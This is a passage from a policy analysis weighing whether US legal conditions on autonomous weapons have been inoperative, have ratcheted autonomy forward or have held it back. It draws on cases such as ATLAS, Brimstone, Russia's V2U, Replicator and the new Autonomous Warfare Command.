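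The Army changed its description of ATLAS within weeks, but there is no public sign that it changed the design. This slightly favours the reading that the condition is inoperative, since an armed force can easily cite a policy to its critics without changing what it builds. The Army may equally have planned from the start for a soldier to decide whether to fire, and described the project badly. If so, the condition could have shaped ATLAS before anyone complained, but so could an ordinary reluctance to let a tank fire on its own.

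### Weapons with more autonomy than their users allow

The best evidence that autonomy has been held back comes from weapons that can do more by themselves than armed forces allow. Just Security writes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but that forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". One example is Anduril's Altius drone, whose operator reportedly makes the final decision on each target. Another is the Switchblade 600, a small drone that dives into its target and explodes. Earlier versions could keep chasing a target after losing their data link, but operators still flew them until the final dive.

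These examples are moderate evidence that autonomy was held back, but weak evidence that postponement was the reason. The users got less autonomy than the engineers could have provided. However, technical limitations may explain the restraint, and Just Security does not report that a lawyer or senior reviewer asked for the Altius arrangement. A company might also keep an operator in charge because its customers prefer it.

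Britain's Brimstone missile is a clearer case of redesign. The original version used radar to find armoured vehicles by itself after launch. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan called for a person to identify the target, so the manufacturer added a laser seeker that let the crew guide the missile to a particular vehicle. Rules of engagement mix law with policy, so this was not a purely legal decision, but it is still fairly good evidence that conditions on the use of force can change a weapon. It is not a case of postponement, however. Commanders were applying their ordinary rules to a war in which a pickup truck might belong to a farmer or a fighter, and Britain had already bought the original missile without waiting for a legal question to be answered.

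Immature technology could explain much of the remaining delay. If so, armed forces would probably allow autonomy where it works well and they badly need it, whether or not the law is settled. Navies have done roughly that with missile defence. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in 2023 that the department had been building autonomy into weapons such as Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun "for decades", according to DefenseScoop. This fits the technical explanation better than the legal one, but it does not rule out a legal effect, because shooting down a missile over the sea also raises fewer legal problems than hunting vehicles on a road.

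### Do programmes follow the softer rules?

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The GAO asked them about six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, which the tenets encourage.

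The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

This is moderate evidence that the softer conditions have no effect in some projects. It is only weak evidence about the senior review, because the GAO surveyed AI tools in general, including programs for surveillance and tactical planning. Some projects were also at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's work, stressed that the tenets came in a memo, not a binding instruction. A programme manager who ignored Directive 3000.09 would be breaking department policy, which is more serious.

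### Russia, Ukraine and Libya

In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming prevents radio control. If so, the V2U is an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The two statements may be compatible, because CSIS's end-to-end autonomy requires a drone that is given only a goal to plan its route, navigate without GPS, find the target and decide how to strike it. A drone could select and attack a target without doing all of that. It is still unclear how often the V2U has actually chosen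 a target in combat, and much of the public information comes from Ukraine, the country it is used to attack.

Ukraine mostly uses narrower functions. With terminal guidance, a pilot chooses a target and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the link. CSIS describes target recognition and help with navigation as routine. In June 2025, during Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could keep flying and prioritise targets after losing their signal. Operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, so the drones were probably semi-autonomous by the American definition, if the groups were specific enough.

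The Libyan government's forces used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, in the country's civil war. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council discussed its possible autonomous use, without a data connection to an operator, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out the precision strikes. An operator could have chosen the target before the drone lost contact, so the missing connection does not settle the dispute.

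None of these cases tests the American condition directly, since Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. The V2U weakens the argument that immature technology alone explains American caution, at least since 2025, though Russia may be willing to accept more mistakes. CSIS attributes Russia's progress partly to its freedom from the "ethical or regulatory limits the West has". This is only weak evidence that such limits have held autonomy back, because CSIS does not identify a Western weapon that they delayed.

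Rivals probably influence American policy more than any unanswered legal question does. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior defence officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This is another condition for building them, and a competitor could meet it while the legal questions remain open. A competitor's decision would not make the weapons lawful, however, so a reviewer could still reject the same kind of weapon that a rival had already fielded.

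### Replicator and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In August 2023 Hicks launched Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap drones within two years. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) pointed to the plan's "immense technological and personnel challenges". Hicks said Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

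The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025, starting with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested roughly $54 billion for the group, about 240 times as much. That is more than twice the roughly $24 billion the Pentagon budgeted for all its unmanned systems from 2007 to 2013, before adjusting for inflation. The figures may not be fully comparable, because the new request could include drone programmes that other offices used to pay for. Congress can also cut the request.

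Even so, drone funding may not pay for software that chooses whom to attack, since drones can also carry supplies, watch a road or hit a target that a pilot selected. The United States is not publicly known to have fielded a fully autonomous weapon meant for attack, though Just Security mentions projects that might eventually qualify, such as Project Whiplash, which is developing autonomous armed jet skis.

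Large numbers of drones nevertheless create pressure for autonomy. CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one small attack drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. At that rate, an army would need 3,000 to 6,000 people to fly 1,000 drones at once. It could do without most of them by automating navigation and sensor monitoring while one person per drone still chose the target. But that would leave 1,000 people choosing targets, each needing a working radio link, so an army that has already bought the drones will have a strong reason to let the software choose.

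The budget request is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon is becoming more committed to drones, but only moderate evidence of a hard-to-reverse shift towards autonomous target selection. If Congress rejected the request, the Pentagon could still return to a smaller programme.

Software that helps staff plan attacks may be harder to give up, because the Pentagon already depends on it. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, a formal programme of record, which normally gives a project a lasting place in the budget. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though planners may have worked on many at the same time. This software was not an autonomous weapon, but its use is fairly strong evidence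 that AI targeting is hard to reverse once it expands, and that expansion has happened mostly outside the directive's conditions.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it would have "service-like authorities", letting it do some of the work of an army or a navy, and that the department would seek the necessary legislation. Hegseth cited Ukraine's ability to adapt quickly and did not present the command as the result of any legal finding. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each service will set up its own component. The services are also creating new career fields for robotics.

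This is the best evidence for a ratchet among the new organisations. A budget can shrink in a year, but officers who have spent ten years in autonomous warfare will expect promotions, posts and equipment. They will also advise future secretaries on whether to restrict the weapons. The Pentagon may not wait for Congress. According to Vincent, its planners wrote in the November memo on the command's deadlines that the Secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation came.

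The commitment can still be reversed. The command has no permanent commander, and the department does not plan to have it working until October 2027. Replicator lasted a little over two years before another organisation replaced it. The command could also spend most of its time on drones whose operators choose the targets.

Congress seems willing to create organisations for autonomous systems and legal limits on them at the same time. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the senior review into law and create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. If both became law, the command would be harder to abolish and the review harder to weaken. Funding and staff would then be harder to cut, without any lasting expansion of what the law permits.

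### The counter-drone guidance

Hegseth's guidance on shooting down drones became public on 2 October 2026. It covers weapons that protect bases and other sites, and aims to speed up safety reviews, radio-frequency permits and software approvals. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must treat delays as operational risks, and that some software approvals should take days or weeks instead of months. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not hold up the defence against drones.

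The guidance keeps legal reviews but changes who handles them. Under the corrected version of 5 November, offices send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. Under the first version, the reviews went through a deputy general counsel. By Vincent's account, neither version alters the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Many of these weapons would probably be exempt from that review anyway, because they defend bases.

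The guidance is weak evidence for a ratchet. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. A lawyer could therefore be recorded as a source of danger for taking an extra month over a difficult weapon, but not for approving it too quickly. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since slow approval can leave soldiers undefended, and a gun that shoots at small drones over a base is much easier to justify than one that hunts people. The new records could also show whether conditions have held weapons back, but the task force may never publish them.

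### Weighing the three readings

The inoperative reading fits the senior review best up to 2022. Extending it to every legal condition would be a mistake, because service lawyers continued to review weapons throughout and their files are mostly secret. If a lawyer told a programme manager in 2016 to add an operator's switch, for example, the public probably would not have heard about it.

The ratchet reading fits funding, organisations and planning software fairly well since late 2025, but it fits permission to use autonomous weapons for attack less well. The 2023 directive loosened the rules mainly for defensive weapons and tightened several others, and no newer text appears to be public. Gallego worried that the update ordered in June could change this, because the President's memorandum also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". If the new directive dropped the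 senior review for attack drones, the case for a ratchet would be much stronger.

It is harder to show that postponement itself helped autonomy advance. The directive lets the services experiment for years before anyone has to approve a weapon, and officials could point to it when critics complained, as the Army did with ATLAS. But the services would probably have experimented without the directive. Russia is a poor comparison because it is fighting a large war and has more urgent reasons to field new drones.

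The view that postponement has held autonomy back has the least public evidence, though it is also the view for which secrecy is most likely to hide evidence. The best evidence would be a decision to postpone a particular weapon because of an unresolved legal question, such as whether one judgment before launch can cover six hours of attacks. No such decision appears to be public. The Brimstone missile shows that rules on the use of force can change a weapon, but British commanders were applying rules they already had.
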